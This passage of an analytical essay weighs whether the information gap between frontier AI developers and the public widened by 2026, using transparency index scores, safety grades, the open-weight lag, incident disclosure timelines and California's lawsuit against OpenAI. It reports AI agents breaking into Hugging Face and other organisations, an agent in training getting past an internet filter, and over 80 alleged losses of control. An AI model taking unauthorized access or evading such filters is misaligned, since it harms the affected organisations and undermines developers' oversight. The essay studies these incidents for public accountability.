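| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average of the nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

(Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The table uses the ones that fit their overall average.)

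The nine companies that the index covered in both years lost 6.1 points on average, compared with 17.2 in the headline figures. About two thirds of the headline drop therefore comes from the change in which companies the index covers. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Excluding them reduces the average loss to 1.9 points, which is too small to mean much given that most of the questions changed.

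Two of the nine companies, IBM and Writer, raise the average, but they sell mainly to businesses and don't compete at the frontier. The other seven all lost points. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which do compete at the frontier, have scores for all three years. Their average rose from 44.5 to 51.8, then fell to 38.3. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta lost 23 points and OpenAI lost 13, while Anthropic gained 10 and Google gained one. The stricter test may explain some of the losses.

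Some of the decline in disclosure has nothing to do with the test. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 16,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. That total could mean 16,000 chips for 19 days or 32,000 for under ten. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such omissions are, but a reader can confirm each one by comparing two documents.

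#### What companies disclose least

The lowest-scoring topics in 2025 were these:

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as its size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and with what benefits | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |

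Only the developer has most of these facts. Testing a finished model reveals little about how much electricity its training used, and nothing about how many people used it last month. By contrast, companies averaged 69% on their acceptable use rules, which customers need and are easy to publish.

Even companies that disclose a lot often leave out what a reader would need to check their claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Only four published the results of risk tests at release.

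Developers give reasons for withholding information. Google argued that computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 indicators. Copyright lawsuits give every company a reason to be vague about data. Wan and colleagues reply that IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so nothing prevents a company from being open about them. They are right, but openness is easier for IBM because frontier rivals have less to learn from its methods than from OpenAI's.

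The index doesn't yet cover 2026. Exame still described the 2025 edition as current on October 13, 2026, so the scores predate California's new disclosure law and the first European fines. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's mandatory summaries of training data to raise scores in 2026, and those summaries cover the topics companies disclose least about.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. A panel of experts grades each company from A to F. Anthropic has led every edition, with a C in December 2024 and a C+ in each edition since.

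Seven panellists graded nine companies in six categories, from risk assessment to governance, for the July 2026 edition, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used public information and what the companies told them. No company earned an A in any category.

These grades are weak evidence about the information gap. Information sharing is only one of the six categories, so a company could improve its overall grade without telling the public anything new. The panellists also rely on judgement, whereas the Stanford researchers mostly count, so a C+ from one panel may not mean the same as a C+ from another. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey, so the panel had less information about them. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit a company that lets people download its models.

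WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier promises. A published commitment gives outsiders something definite to compare with a company's later behaviour. When a company replaces a firm promise with a flexible one, outsiders can less often show that the company has broken it, even if the company publishes just as many pages.

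### Waiting for weights that anyone can download

Outsiders can get white-box access to some models without asking permission, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their weights. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimate had risen to about four months by September 2026.

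Mozilla separately estimated from METR's time horizons that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 takes log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8 doublings, so the open models were about 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months behind.

It is hard to tell whether the delay is getting longer. Epoch's two estimates suggest that it is. But Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up within about 11 months. Neither trend should carry much weight, since a single release can change the picture. Mozilla compared the models on September 1, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. (Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's.)

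The delay puts a rough limit on how long outsiders wait before they can look inside a model about as capable as the best closed one. It starts at the closed model's release, so it excludes any earlier period when the developer used the model internally. For Claude Mythos Preview, that period was at least 42 days, and including it would make the total wait five to six months.

An open model with the same test scores as a closed one is still a different model. Karvonen and Marks's findings about hiring bias in open models are a good reason to suspect similar causes in other models, but nobody can learn from Qwen's weights why Astra rejected a particular applicant. Open weights also don't reveal how the developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included enough information about the training data to meet the usual definition of open source.

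Outsiders also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Mistral's flagship was open in the 2024 transparency index and closed in the 2025 one.

### How quickly incidents come out

Another way to measure the gap is to compare when the developer and the public each learned of a particular event. In 2026, several developers' AI agents gained unauthorized access to computer systems. The table covers three such events for which public accounts give enough dates for this comparison.

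| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 for the break-in; July 20 at the earliest for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face |
| Claude models breached three organisations during Anthropic's security tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
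| An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the second case. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the third.

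The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in three days after it ended, when Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably done it. Until then, neither the public nor OpenAI knew who was responsible, although OpenAI had the agents' records throughout and apparently had not read them. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

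Anthropic's disclosure took much longer. If the earliest breach happened in April, the public learned of it between 91 and 120 days later. The dates above don't show how much of that time Anthropic knew about the breach without disclosing it, which matters a lot in judging the company. The September incident at OpenAI became public within five days.

Three events are too few to show that disclosure got faster over the year. A bigger problem is that the table can only include incidents that have become public. If ten incidents happen in a year, and five become public after 10 days and the other five after 400, the average calculated at the end of the year will be 10 days instead of the true 205, because the slow half is still secret.

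The incidents that become public may also differ in kind from those that don't. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could detect an intrusion and announce it. A small business might never notice that an agent had briefly misused its server, and the public would then depend entirely on the developer to disclose it. KPBS reports that Meta, which is not in the table, has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

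### Disclosure through a lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI suggests that much is hidden from the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information later that month. He sued the company on November 16. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

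The state claims that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the claim is right, the public learned the number from a prosecutor 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended.

A count of incidents is much less informative than a list. "Loss of control" could describe an agent that visited a forbidden web page or one that broke into a company, so a total of 80 doesn't show how many were serious. The Attorney General's office alleges that in some of the incidents, agents got into databases of code and government databases holding sensitive health information, and compromised OpenAI's own systems. But the office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents.

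The complaint, quoted by The Vanguard USA from the news site CyberScoop, says OpenAI's reply to the subpoenas included "just a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

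Both accounts could be largely true. The investigators' report on Hugging Face is one of the most detailed public descriptions of an AI incident, but it covers only one of 80 incidents. OpenAI chose which one to open up, though it had little choice because Hugging Face had already made the incident public.

In the suit, the Attorney General's office also says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). To prove this, the state will probably need internal messages showing what staff knew and when. The case may take years, and a settlement could keep those messages private.

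The public also now knows more about OpenAI than about any other AI developer. A reader who ranked developers by their number of published incidents would conclude that OpenAI is the most dangerous, which may be unfair if others have had as many incidents but have not been subpoenaed.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI also voluntarily published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives a measure of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that.

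Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a document and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that really came next a probability p₁ in the first position, p₂ in the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. If it used natural logarithms, as is usual, readers can convert the results into a typical probability for the correct token.

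| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model whose mathematical results Pachocki calls groundbreaking | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences in perplexity score look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score fell, and that nobody knew in advance what they would be. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

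The figures give outsiders a rare view of several years of progress inside OpenAI, and they include a model it had not released. They show progress speeding up steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI taking part in the work.

Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in AI between 2023 and late 2025. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training and from letting models reason at length, and Pachocki agrees that written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity.

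Outsiders cannot check the figures. The test text is OpenAI's private code, and the company admits it set aside only a small amount of it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the scores of older models relative to newer ones. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts it, but neither can rerun the test.

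With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text and reported an error of 0.819 per token, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Other developers' figures wouldn't be, so Microsoft suggests measuring error per byte of text instead. It also suggests finding test material that every laboratory can use.

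Anthropic had not published figures equivalent to OpenAI's. Thezvi thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since the quiet period after Anthropic's stock market listing restricted what it could announce until December 14. Nathan Calvin, whom Thezvi quotes, suspects that METR saw such figures in its investigation of Anthropic and that the company redacted them from the public version, though he says he has no inside information. His stronger argument is that figures OpenAI was willing to publish can't be all that commercially sensitive. Google's argument that numbers about training would help its competitors is also harder to accept now that a competitor has released some of its own.

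### Weighing the evidence

The gap has probably widened for members of the public, though the answer may differ for other outsiders. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta's and OpenAI's scores in the transparency index fell by more than Anthropic's and Google's rose, and companies in general disclosed least about data, computing and use. Meanwhile, frontier developers have had more to disclose. Some now use models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can try them, and one of these developers, if California is right, had dozens of incidents that it hadn't made public.

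The gap has narrowed for a few organisations. METR, Apollo Research and others have more money and access than they did in 2023, and regulators in California and Brussels receive reports that companies used to keep to themselves. Much of this information does not reach the public, who benefit from it only if those who have seen it can publish what they found or act on it.

The strongest evidence that the public's position has also improved comes from the second half of 2026, when the Hugging Face reports, several admissions by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the perplexity figures all came out within about four months. This was partly because companies had more break-ins to report that year. Much of the information also came out under pressure from a victim that had already gone public or an attorney general with a subpoena. Companies had similarly written their 2024 reports because researchers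 asked for them, and disclosure that depends on outside pressure can stop when the pressure does.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap has widened for the public, though it is stronger on how companies build their models than on how the models misbehave. A 2026 edition of the transparency index could change that assessment if it kept most of its indicators, because it would allow the first fair comparison between two years since 2024. A dated list of OpenAI's 80 incidents could also change it. The dates would show whether the company knew of most of them by the summer and kept them from the public for months, or found them in the autumn by searching old logs and until then had known little more than everybody else.
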